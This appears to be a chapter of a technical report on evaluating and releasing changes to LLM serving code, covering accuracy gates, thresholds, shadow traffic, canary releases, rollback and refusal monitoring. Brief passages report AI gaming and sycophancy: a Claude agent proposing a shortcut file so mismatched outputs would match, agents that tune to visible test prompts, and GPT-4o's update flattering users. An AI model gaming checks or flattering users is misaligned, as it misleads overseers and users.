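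Amazon has published a similar test structure for AWS Neuron, its software for running models on its own chips. The tests cover individual components, logits and benchmark tasks. The component tests compare parts such as attention with Hugging Face's versions. According to AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines*, a simple comparison measures each error relative to the largest expected value. If the expected values are 100 and 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the second counts as negligible, although it is 100% of that value. A failure in this comparison only produces a note for engineers, and a separate statistical comparison determines whether the code is blocked.

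Tests that need a lot of compute often run only when a person requests them. vLLM does not run its full tests on a proposed change by default. A reviewer starts them by labeling the change as ready. NVIDIA's *CI/CD* page for NeMo RL, a training library, describes a similar system of labels, though every push to the main branch triggers functional tests on GPUs.

NVIDIA also documents a command that lets developers skip the tests for TensorRT-LLM, its inference engine, if they give a written reason. The command's help text, reproduced in a change by syuoni (2025), warns that skipping tests is dangerous. NVIDIA's *Continuous Integration Overview* says that anyone who adds a test to the list of disabled ones should include a bug link or a brief explanation. An expiry date would also help, because it would give someone a reason to look at the entry again.

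The written reason for a change can be wrong. In March 2026, a vLLM test kept failing because Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, scored too low on GSM8K. *Lower Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16 GSM8K accuracy threshold to 0.91* (SandishKumarHN, 2026) proposed reducing the expected score from 0.93. The contributor wrote that recent changes to speculative decoding had slightly lowered the score, to between 0.91 and 0.92. One maintainer marked the change as ready.

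A second maintainer, Matthew Bonanni, looked at the test log and found the real score was 0.742. The test also allowed a shortfall of 0.08, so a score of 0.91 would have passed anyway. The changes blamed in the description were in code the test did not use. Bonanni asked for a fix instead of a lower threshold, and the contributor withdrew the proposal.

The contributor then found a bug, described in SandishKumarHN's *Fix backup token index in async spec decode* (2026). The engine sometimes gave the small model in speculative decoding a placeholder, −1, instead of the last real token. Correcting this did not fully restore the score, and Bonanni had to make a second fix. The lower threshold would not have made this test pass, but it would have let larger score drops through later. An override record should therefore include the measured score and the log, which the second maintainer needed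 in order to see the mistake.

### Choosing a threshold

Many gates compare one benchmark score with a fixed minimum. By default, vLLM's accuracy gate lets a score fall by up to 8% of its expected value. In *Add opt-in statistically-calibrated lm-eval accuracy gate*, yongzhe2160cs (2026) points out that this allowance ignores the number of questions. If the expected score is 75.5%, the minimum is about 69.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by only about 1.4 points, but a real loss of 3 to 5 points can still pass. With very few questions, the gate can fail a model that hasn't changed.

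The draft proposes to compare the minimum with a cautious estimate of the true score, the lower end of a Wilson interval:

L = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured score, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. A model that scores 72% on 100 questions has a lower limit of about 64% and fails. With 1,000 questions, the limit is about 69.6%, and the model just passes. Using the lower limit prevents a lucky result on a small test from passing, but the 8% allowance remains, so a fall of 3.5 points can still pass. The draft lets a developer set the allowance to zero.

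TensorRT-LLM calculates its thresholds from error rates that developers choose. In syuoni's version, the defaults are a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a drop in score of a specified size. For two independent scores near 50%, each based on 1,000 questions, the standard formula would put the threshold about 3.7 points below the reference score. The gate would then catch a drop of about 5.6 points 80% of the time, and smaller drops less often.

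Gates that compare results question by question can detect much smaller accuracy losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies McNemar's test to benchmark answers from an original and an optimized model. The paper reports that this method can reliably detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy and did not flag optimizations that should be lossless.

The quick test in SGLang's guide, described there as a sanity check, uses only 200 GSM8K questions. For a model that gets 90% right, the score typically varies by about 2 percentage points by chance.

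Nondeterminism also leads developers to set loose thresholds. One SGLang test compared a model's text with and without chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces. The test often failed because the wording varied slightly, so BBuf (2025) replaced the exact comparison with ROUGE-L, a score based on the words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L can catch gibberish but is a poor check for a changed decision, because adding "not" to a 50-word answer would leave the two texts about 99% similar by this measure.

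### False alarms

A broad suite may run dozens of checks. With 20 independent checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a change that has no effect still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing at least one. Engineers who see a failure on most harmless changes will soon ignore failures.

To compare the remedies, suppose a real fault affects only one of the 20 checks, and that check would catch it 80% of the time at the usual threshold.

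| Rule | False alarm on a harmless change | Affected check catches the fault | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any failure at 5% | 64% | 80% | None |
| Use a 0.25% threshold for each check | 5% | 37% | None |
| Rerun failures on new prompts, and block if they fail again | 5% | 64% | About 5% |
| Rerun failures on four times as many new prompts | 5% | 80% | About 20% |
| Combine all 20 into one average | 5% | 14% | None |

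Rerunning a failed check with a larger set of new prompts looks best here. On average, one of the 20 checks fails by chance, so the team runs the larger test on only that one, and the larger test almost never misses a fault of this size. The prompts must be new because repeating the same ones with greedy decoding would mostly repeat the same result, whether or not it came from chance.

Averaging works badly in this example because the 19 unaffected checks dilute the fault's effect. It works much better when a fault slightly worsens the results of every check. *When LLMs get significantly worse* gives three ways to combine several benchmarks into one decision. A team could use a combined test for general quality and keep separate checks for refusals.

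Automatic retries are common in ordinary software testing, and the TensorRT-LLM change by syuoni passed only after some tests ran again. A retry makes sense after a server crash, but accepting any later pass after a failed accuracy test gives a bad change another chance to get through. A change that fails the test 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

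Whichever rule a team chooses, if the model helps even once with a request it must never answer, the team should block the release until someone has read that answer.

### How review has failed

A review gate works only if employees cannot bypass it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X without authorization. The bot then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Fortune (2025) reported that in February another employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

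After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock. To be effective, a review rule has to be enforced by the deployment system, which should refuse any prompt without a recorded approval. The rule also has to cover the code that assembles the prompt. Less than two months after the May incident, a code change brought back old instructions, and a rule that covered only prompt edits would have missed it.

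Anthropic reviewed the change that caused the Claude Code caching bug but missed the bug. Opus 4.7 later found it when given the related repositories, but Anthropic reports that the older Opus 4.6 did not. In response, Anthropic gave its code review tool access to more repositories.

This is encouraging but thin evidence for AI review. It covers one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company does not report how many false warnings the models gave or how they did on harmless changes. The bug was also a logical error, so the result is weak evidence that AI review would catch faults that depend on a compiler or on a model's weights.

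In the Nemotron case, Google's AI reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, did not comment on the proposal to lower the threshold. The diff replaced one number with another, and the error was in the description and could be found only by checking the test log. When the contributor later submitted the bug fix, the same tool pointed out that a new test had a misleading name. The name implied that the old code went wrong only with one kind of scheduling, but the code had always been off by one. An AI reviewer that could read test logs or run the tests itself might have caught the first error too.

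After length limits in Claude Code's prompt reduced coding quality, Anthropic adopted stricter rules for prompts. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and continues to test the effect of removing individual lines. It restricts instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout.

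Removing one line at a time from the complete prompt can reveal harm that depends on other lines, because those lines are still there. But it can miss harm that either of two lines would cause by itself, because removing one makes no difference while the other remains. Removing every pair in a 200-line prompt would take 19,900 runs, so engineers would have to choose pairs that seem likely to cause the same harm.

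OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a release that passed its evaluations but raised doubts among people who had tried it. It changed the model's training, so it is only an analogy for serving code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the problem came from combining several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

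Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose not to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's rules made this outcome more likely. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' judgment.

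The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before the release, and argues that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. Among 100 independent checks at the 5% level, about five would fail by chance. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so the case does not show that a tester's doubt should always stop a release. A more modest rule would require someone to turn the doubt into a specific test before the release goes ahead. For this release, a few dozen test conversations in which a user proposed something foolish might have been enough.

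### When a change calls for a new safety assessment

The European Union's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but enforcement of the legal rules behind it began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models that could cause large-scale harm. Under the chapter, companies should assess the risk of such harm before release and again after certain changes.

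The provisions on reassessment apply based on a change's effects and do not mention kernels, sampling or quantization. A company must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that a change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include changes in what a model can do or tends to do, such as those from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

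A top-p rewrite that alters 0.2% of answers would almost certainly not qualify. The coarser 8-bit cache format that removed 30% of Qwen's refusals in one experiment might qualify, since the chapter also treats weaker safety measures as a change in risk. But a company that checked only speed and text quality would have no reason to suspect that the risk had changed. The rule about effects therefore works only if the company already tests serving changes for effects on safety.

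A full assessment would be too slow for routine changes. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but engineers may change serving code every day. They also call for lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that the company chooses, and suggest defining those points by time, user access or inference compute, among other things. A company could add "any new number format" or "any change to the sampling code" to its list of trigger points and use the middle tier of gates as the lighter evaluation.

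METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies that want to follow the code. The template includes trigger points during deployment for light and full evaluations, and an earlier version has a section on reassessment after material changes. Companies still have to decide which serving changes count.

The code also has a shortcut for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. Among other conditions, its scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not raise the risk. This condition makes sense for dangerous abilities, but a serving fault that made a model worse at everything would also meet it. A further condition rules out known differences in safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk, but again, the company has to look for such differences to know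 about them.

### Urgent fixes and tuning to the test

Gates also delay fixes. If a service answers 10 million requests a day and a fault makes 1% of the answers bad, a six-hour gate on the fix means 25,000 more bad answers. An engineer dealing with such a fault has good reason to want an exception to the gate.

The simplest exception is for returning to a version that has already passed. The team knows how that version behaves and usually needs to check only that the rest of the system still works with it. A rollback can still take time. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI was trying to avoid causing new problems.

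New code deserves more caution, even in an emergency. The sampling rewrite that exposed Claude's top-k fault in 2025 was itself a fix. A reasonable compromise is to run the quick numerical checks and a small set of refusal prompts, release the fix with a second engineer's approval, and run the remaining tests within a day. If nobody has run them by then, the system can alert whoever approved the exception.

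Tuning to the test is harder to prevent, partly because it can happen without bad intent. An engineer who tries ten versions of a kernel and submits the one with the best score has selected partly for luck. An AI agent that can see the test prompts may find a shortcut that works only on them. Hiding some prompts from authors and replacing them regularly helps with both problems, as does recording every attempt, not just the one that passed.

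The person who wants to merge a change should also not be able to lower the threshold that blocks it. A team can separate these roles with little effort by requiring that any threshold change be proposed separately, with the latest scores attached automatically, and approved by someone who owns the evaluation. In the Nemotron case, if the score of 0.742 had been attached, reviewers would have seen immediately that it contradicted the description.

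## Shadow traffic, canary releases and rollback

Tests before a merge use requests that someone wrote or saved, but customers also send requests that nobody expected. With shadow traffic, a team can test new code on these too, by sending it copies of real requests and comparing its results with the old version's. Users see only the old version's results. In a canary release, a small share of users receive the new version's answers, and the team compares these with everyone else's before releasing the new version to more users. Both methods come from ordinary web services and need some adjustment for language models.

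### How Anthropic checked its move to Rust

TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that Claude quickly wrote a first Rust version of Anthropic's Messages API, but that getting it ready for customers took months. The API had started in 2023 as little more than a relay. By late 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026), it also checked each request, converted it to the model's input format, split it into tokens and screened it with safety classifiers. It then sorted the model's output into text, reasoning and tool calls.

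Anthropic first relied on about 700 integration tests, which check that components work together. The tests were tied to the Python code, so moving the code meant rewriting them too. A check of the rewritten tests found that more than 100 assertions, the lines that specify the required result, had become weaker. If an assertion that required one particular tool call now accepts any tool call, faulty code can pass. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations recommends rewriting tests as external calls that can run against both the old code and the new.

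Testing every combination of features was also infeasible. Twenty on-off features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and testing each for one second would take about 12 days for a single model.

In April 2026, the Rust version passed about 98% of the tests, but the model input it produced matched the Python version's for only about a quarter of production requests. Such a gap can arise because a test suite may cover a feature only once or twice, even if customers use it often. For example, ten independent differences that each affected 13% of requests would leave only 25% unaffected (0.87¹⁰).

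One difference was that the Python version wrote emoji and certain other characters as character codes, while the Rust version wrote the characters themselves. In Python's standard JSON output, for example, a grinning face becomes the 12 characters `\ud83d\ude00`. Claude accepts almost any text, so a prompt that differs by a few bytes causes no error but may still change the answer. An engineer might reasonably prefer the plain emoji, but that would be a second change that needs its own evidence.

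To find such differences, Anthropic used shadow traffic roughly as follows:

1. The Python version turned a real request into input for the model, and the Rust version did the same with a copy.
2. A program compared the two inputs.
3. The model ran once.
4. Both versions processed the model's output into a reply.
5. The program compared the replies, and the user received the one from the Python version.

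Running the model only once kept the copy from counting toward the customer's bill and usage limits. It also removed sampling randomness from the comparison. If the two inputs are identical, and both versions turn the same output into the same reply, the rewrite has not changed the behavior for that request.

Anthropic says it did not read users' requests or Claude's replies during this work. For each mismatch, the system recorded only the processing stage, where in the text the difference began, and how long it was. The same bug usually leaves the same pattern in these records. If the Rust version left out a 900-character instruction, for instance, the records would show many prompts 900 characters short at the same stage.

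A program grouped the records every 10 to 30 minutes and alerted a coordinating Claude agent when it found a new pattern. The coordinator assigned another agent to each pattern. That agent couldn't see the user's text, so it had to guess the cause, write its own request that produced the same mismatch, and edit the Rust code until the two versions agreed. Comparing inputs took less than a second because the model didn't have to run. After an engineer approved the fix, the team checked that the pattern had disappeared from production traffic.

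In mid-May, one of the largest remaining mismatches came from the web search tool, whose description was missing from the Rust version's prompts. Claude proposed copying the description into a file for the new code to read. The outputs then matched, but engineers rejected the shortcut. The Rust version would have to get the description from an internal service before launch, so the file would have been temporary. The copy would also have gone out of date as soon as someone edited the original, and a comparison made before that edit could not have shown the problem.

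Engineers wrote down why they rejected such fixes so that later agents could avoid the same mistakes. In June, Claude turned about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited. One rule required agents to copy the Python version's behavior exactly and never guess at it. Claude then checked the existing Rust code against this rule and found seven more guesses. The old API was still gaining features, so the team also added a check that required anyone changing the Python code to deal with the Rust version too.

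Anthropic moved general traffic to the Rust version in September without interrupting the service. 日本時事新聞 reports that processor use per request fell by about 70%. The figures come from Anthropic's account of its own project, but the gap between 98% and a quarter is strong evidence that differences in a model's input can be widespread even when a test result is good.

### When the model has to run twice

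Anthropic's method tests the code around the model. A new kernel or number format changes the model's own arithmetic, so a shadow comparison has to run the model again. Copying 1% of a service's traffic to the new version raises its computing costs by about 1%.

When answers are sampled, the team could count flips, as in a behavioral regression test. It could also compare the two versions' probabilities on the old version's answer, as in an offline comparison of logits. The comparison takes much less compute time than generating a second answer because the new version can process the whole text in one pass. The copied requests should arrive at the same rate and in the same mix as live ones, or the shadow servers will run smaller batches and use different kernels.

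Shadow traffic cannot show how a long conversation with the new version would have gone, because users are replying to the old version. If the old version helps with a user's second message and the new version would have refused, the third message responds to help that the new version would not have given. With agents, the shadow system also has to block actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, or simulate their results. Some faults will therefore remain hidden until real users receive the new version's answers.

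### A canary release, step by step

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its site reliability guidance, defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. Users who receive the change form the canary group, and the control group stays on the old version. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail.

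For a new sampling kernel, the process could work like this:

1. Assign users to groups at random, with 1% in the canary and another 1% in the control. Keep each user in the same group for the whole test.
2. Run both groups at the same time, on the same mix of chips, regions and load.
3. Choose the metrics and their acceptable limits before looking at any results.
4. Wait through a soak period, a fixed time during which the canary does not grow.
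5. Stop at once if a metric crosses its emergency limit. Otherwise, make the decision at the end of the period.
6. Expand to a larger share of traffic and repeat the evaluation, or return the canary users to the old version.

Random assignment matters because a group chosen for convenience may differ from the rest. If the canary contains only free accounts, or only one region, its refusal rate may be higher than the control's for reasons unrelated to the kernel. Employees are unrepresentative too. In 2026, Anthropic's own experiments kept many of its staff from encountering the Claude Code caching bug.

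Google warns against replacing the old version entirely and comparing results before and after, because other things also change over time. Students might ask for more homework help on a Sunday evening, and a news event might prompt thousands of questions about weapons. If the canary and control run at the same time, such changes affect both. The control can be just part of the rest of the service. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes an automated Google service that checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. This comparison therefore won't expose a fault that both versions share.

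The soak period should include the busiest part of the day, when performance problems usually appear. For language models, heavier traffic also produces larger batches. The approximate top-k fault in Claude depended partly on batch size, so a canary that ran only on quiet servers could have missed it.

Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time. Overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results, and engineers have to keep track of more versions when something goes wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic deployed a TPU configuration and new sampling code within about a day of each other, and both turned out to be faulty.

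A canary is best at detecting large failures. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a first phase of a few hours to a day that can detect a fivefold rise in crashes or 200 milliseconds of extra delay. Subtler comparisons come in later stages, when 10%, 50% and then all of the traffic uses the new version. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. That estimate is for ordinary software, in which a failed request is usually easy to recognize.

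### When a bad answer counts as a success

Web servers attach a status code to every reply. A code of 200 means success, and codes from 500 to 599 mean the server failed. Google considers these codes and response time the best metrics for its example service, because they track problems that users notice. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, similarly recommends starting with response time, errors and how close the machines are to their limits.

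A serving fault can leave the usual metrics unchanged. If a sampler drops the most probable token, the server still returns text with a 200 status code at normal speed. Some faults could even improve these metrics. Refusals are often short, so a version that wrongly refused many requests would finish them sooner and use less compute.

The team therefore also has to measure some property of the answers. Google suggests using at most about a dozen metrics, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. Bad releases pass if the limits on these metrics are too loose, but if the limits are too strict, harmless releases fail so often that engineers start to ignore the canary.

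A single overall score can hide a serious failure. Spinnaker suggests 95 as a starting point for a passing score, and a score of exactly 95 passes. If 20 metrics have equal weight and the score is the percentage that pass, a release can go ahead despite failing one metric, which could be the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests. Spinnaker advises putting critical metrics in their own group. For safety metrics, it would be sensible to stop the release if any one of them fails.

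### Finding a fault in a small part of the traffic

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Claude's routing fault reached at first in 2025, and raises visible failures among them from 1% to 5%. Other requests continue to fail 1% of the time. The overall failure rate becomes

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.032%

The change is only 0.032 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the team would need this many requests in each group:

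n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01032 × 0.98968) / 0.00032² ≈ 1.5 million

If the team instead compares only requests that reach the affected pool of servers with similar requests in the control group, the calculation becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.04² ≈ 280

The fault is the same size in both calculations, but the first comparison mixes each affected request with 124 unaffected ones.

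The canary still needs about 35,000 requests for 280 of them, or 0.8%, to reach that pool. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a 1% canary would receive 35,000 requests in about eight hours, but it would need more than two weeks to receive 1.5 million.

Engineers don't usually know in advance which servers are faulty, so they should split the results by chip type, region and route. Three chip types, five regions and four routes make 60 combinations. To limit false alarms, they can divide the 5% threshold by 60, which raises the number of requests needed in each combination from 280 to about 630, still far below 1.5 million. The rarest combinations may need a longer canary or their own test requests.

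The split works only if the logs record where each request went and the team compares similar requests. Long-context servers normally handle long documents, which may produce more failures on any server. To detect misrouting, the team should compare short requests on those servers with short requests elsewhere.

Sticky routing increases the required sample because requests from the same user are not independent. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between their results is ρ, the increase is a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 280 requests become about 810, from roughly 40 users.

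Assigning whole users to a version is still better than assigning each request separately. Otherwise, a conversation would contain answers from both versions, and a fault in one could affect later answers from the other. Faults that build up over several turns, like the Claude Code caching bug, also appear only if users stay on the same version.

### What to monitor for safety

The total refusal rate is a poor measure of whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a new version complies with 10% of these, up from 5%. If the old version refused 2% of all requests, the new one refuses 1.995%. The team would need about 123 million requests per group to detect that change. If the team looked only at harmful requests, it would need about 430 of them per group, which it could collect from about 430,000 requests per group.

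The team can run the same classifier on incoming requests in both groups and compare how often the model refuses the flagged requests. The classifier should see only the user's first message, because later messages may be responses to that version's answers. The team should also check that the serving change hasn't altered the classifier's input. If a new prompt format made the classifier miss half of the harmful requests, the number of flags would fall and the service might look safer.

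No single signal covers every kind of fault.

| Signal | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of requests flagged as harmful | Lost refusals | The classifier misses some harmful requests |
| Refusals of other requests | New refusals of legitimate questions | The mix of questions varies |
| Classifier flags on answers | Harmful text that reached users | False alarms and missed cases |
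| Unexpected languages or characters | Corrupted tokens | Misses wrong words in the expected language |
| User reports | Faults that no metric covers | Arrive late, and people who got harmful help rarely complain |

If the system attaches the software version, chip type and server to each user report, engineers can compare the number of reports per 1,000 users in the canary and control groups.

Privacy limits how much of this a team can verify. A classifier can count refusals without anyone reading a conversation, but the count may be wrong, and reading the text is the most direct way to find out. The team can estimate the classifier's error rate on its own test prompts and on conversations that users have submitted as feedback, but neither is a random sample of private traffic. Reporting on small groups also risks privacy, because a report on a rare topic in one language and region might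 describe a single person.

Difference records like Anthropic's are a good compromise when a change should leave text identical, since any mismatch is a fault and its position and length help identify it. They are less useful when a kernel changes how the model words its answers, because knowing that two answers diverge at character 40 does not tell a reviewer whether either is harmful.

**Continuous evaluation** avoids part of the privacy problem because the company owns the prompts. The team regularly sends test questions through the live service and scores the answers, which engineers may read. These tests can also detect changes that no release caused, such as a failing machine or a load balancer that starts sending requests elsewhere.

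Test requests need to reach every part of the service. If the testing program uses one account and the routing is sticky, thousands of questions may go to the same healthy server. Using a new account for each of 1,000 questions would send only about eight to a pool that receives 0.8% of traffic, and at a 5% failure rate those eight would produce an average of 0.4 failures. Sending a fixed set of questions directly to each pool is more effective, with a smaller set sent through the normal router to check that requests go where they should.

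### Looking at the results more than once

Stopping a canary as soon as a difference becomes significant increases false alarms, and teams are tempted to do this because most canary systems display results as they arrive. If a team checks a harmless change at ten evenly spaced times and stops at the first p-value below 5%, its chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Requiring a p-value below about 1% at each check brings the chance of a false alarm back to roughly 5%.

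Acting on early good results is more dangerous than acting on early bad ones. If a team expands a canary as soon as the refusal rate looks acceptable, or keeps extending a failed test until it passes, a harmful version is more likely to pass by chance. The team can therefore use different rules for stopping and expanding. It can check for serious harm every hour and stop on fairly weak evidence, because a false alarm only delays the release. It should expand only after the planned number of requests, and only if the data rule out a loss larger than the limit it set beforehand.

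### Rolling back

A rollback returns traffic to the previous version. During a canary this can be quick, because most of the service is still running that version and the router only has to move the canary users back. After a full release, the team may have to load the old software onto thousands of machines. Keeping some servers on the old version for a day or two after the release costs money, but the router can send traffic back to them if a rollback is needed.

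The team should decide in advance what triggers a rollback and who can order one. Automatic rollback suits clear signals, such as a jump in server errors. Google's guidance also allows the system to pause and call a person, which makes sense for a small rise in a classifier's flags. If the model gives a confirmed harmful answer of a kind it must never give, the system should roll back before engineers investigate.

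Restoring the old code doesn't undo everything the new code did. Conversations may already contain harmful or nonsensical answers, which the old version will process as part of the prompt. The team may need to end those conversations or remove the answers from their history. It should also delete any cached results that the faulty version computed.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied how Microsoft staff responded to 156 severe incidents in a large inference service between April and June 2025. Five engineers classified the incidents by cause. When they relabeled a sample of 31, about 90% of the labels matched.

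| Category | Share | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Wrong deployment templates, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or incorrect request headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 4% | Rollout problems, faulty alerts |

Automated monitoring detected 115 of the incidents, or 74%, before customers reported them. The first effective responses were as follows:

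| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only, with no other action | 75 | 48% |
| Urgent change to code or configuration | 44 | 28% |
| More computing capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restarting machines | 14 | 9% |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 7 | 4% |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 1% |

The list has no separate entry for rollbacks, though some may be among the urgent changes. Ranganathan and colleagues conclude that restarting machines and moving traffic restore service faster than urgent changes, which take longest because engineers have to validate them. In May, a quarter of incidents took more than about 49 hours to resolve, up from 32 hours in April, which the study attributes to manual work.

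The evidence that particular responses worked is fairly weak. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February to 0.47% in March after engineers changed how the service kept long connections open. Google warns about this kind of before-and-after comparison, although the researchers say they checked that no other fixes or added capacity overlapped with the change.

The study also has little data on silent errors. All 156 incidents had an HTTP error code, and only about five involved invalid output caused by a wrong configuration. A model that stopped refusing some requests would probably not have triggered these alarms or received a high severity rating. The 74% detection rate therefore applies to failures that servers can detect.

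Moving traffic to other servers can help with silent errors too, if they affect only some servers. But the requests may then run on different chips or a different software version, where the model could answer differently. Teams that automate the move should test the backup servers' answers, including refusals, before an emergency.

### Exposing users to a change in safety

A canary release is an experiment on people who usually don't know they are in it. Few would object to testing a new button color this way, but a change that might weaken refusals is harder to justify, because it could harm a distressed user or the target of someone else's harmful request, and the target can't agree to take part.

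A canary exposes fewer people to a change than a full release does, which is the usual argument for it, but it exposes more people than continued testing without users. In the earlier example, a canary needed about 430 harmful requests to detect a rise in compliance from 5% to 10%. At the 10% rate, it would give harmful answers to about 43 of those requests, roughly 22 more than the old version. Sending copies of the same requests to the new version as shadow traffic would give similar evidence without showing anyone the new version's answers.

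A team should use test prompts and shadow traffic, not a canary, to find out whether a change weakens refusals. It should start the canary only when these methods have ruled out a weakening larger than the limit the team set. The canary can then expose problems they miss, such as faults that appear over many turns.

If vulnerable users are excluded from the canary to protect them, they first receive the new version in the full release, when a fault would reach all of them at once. It may be better to include them at a later stage with closer monitoring. Employees are a reasonable first group because they can consent to an early trial, though few of them are likely to send the requests that matter most.

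The objection is weaker when a change is meant to make the model safer, because a long canary keeps the control group on the more dangerous version. If the old version is giving harmful answers now, a short canary that checks for crashes and gross faults may be enough before the fix goes to everyone. The slower comparisons can continue afterwards.
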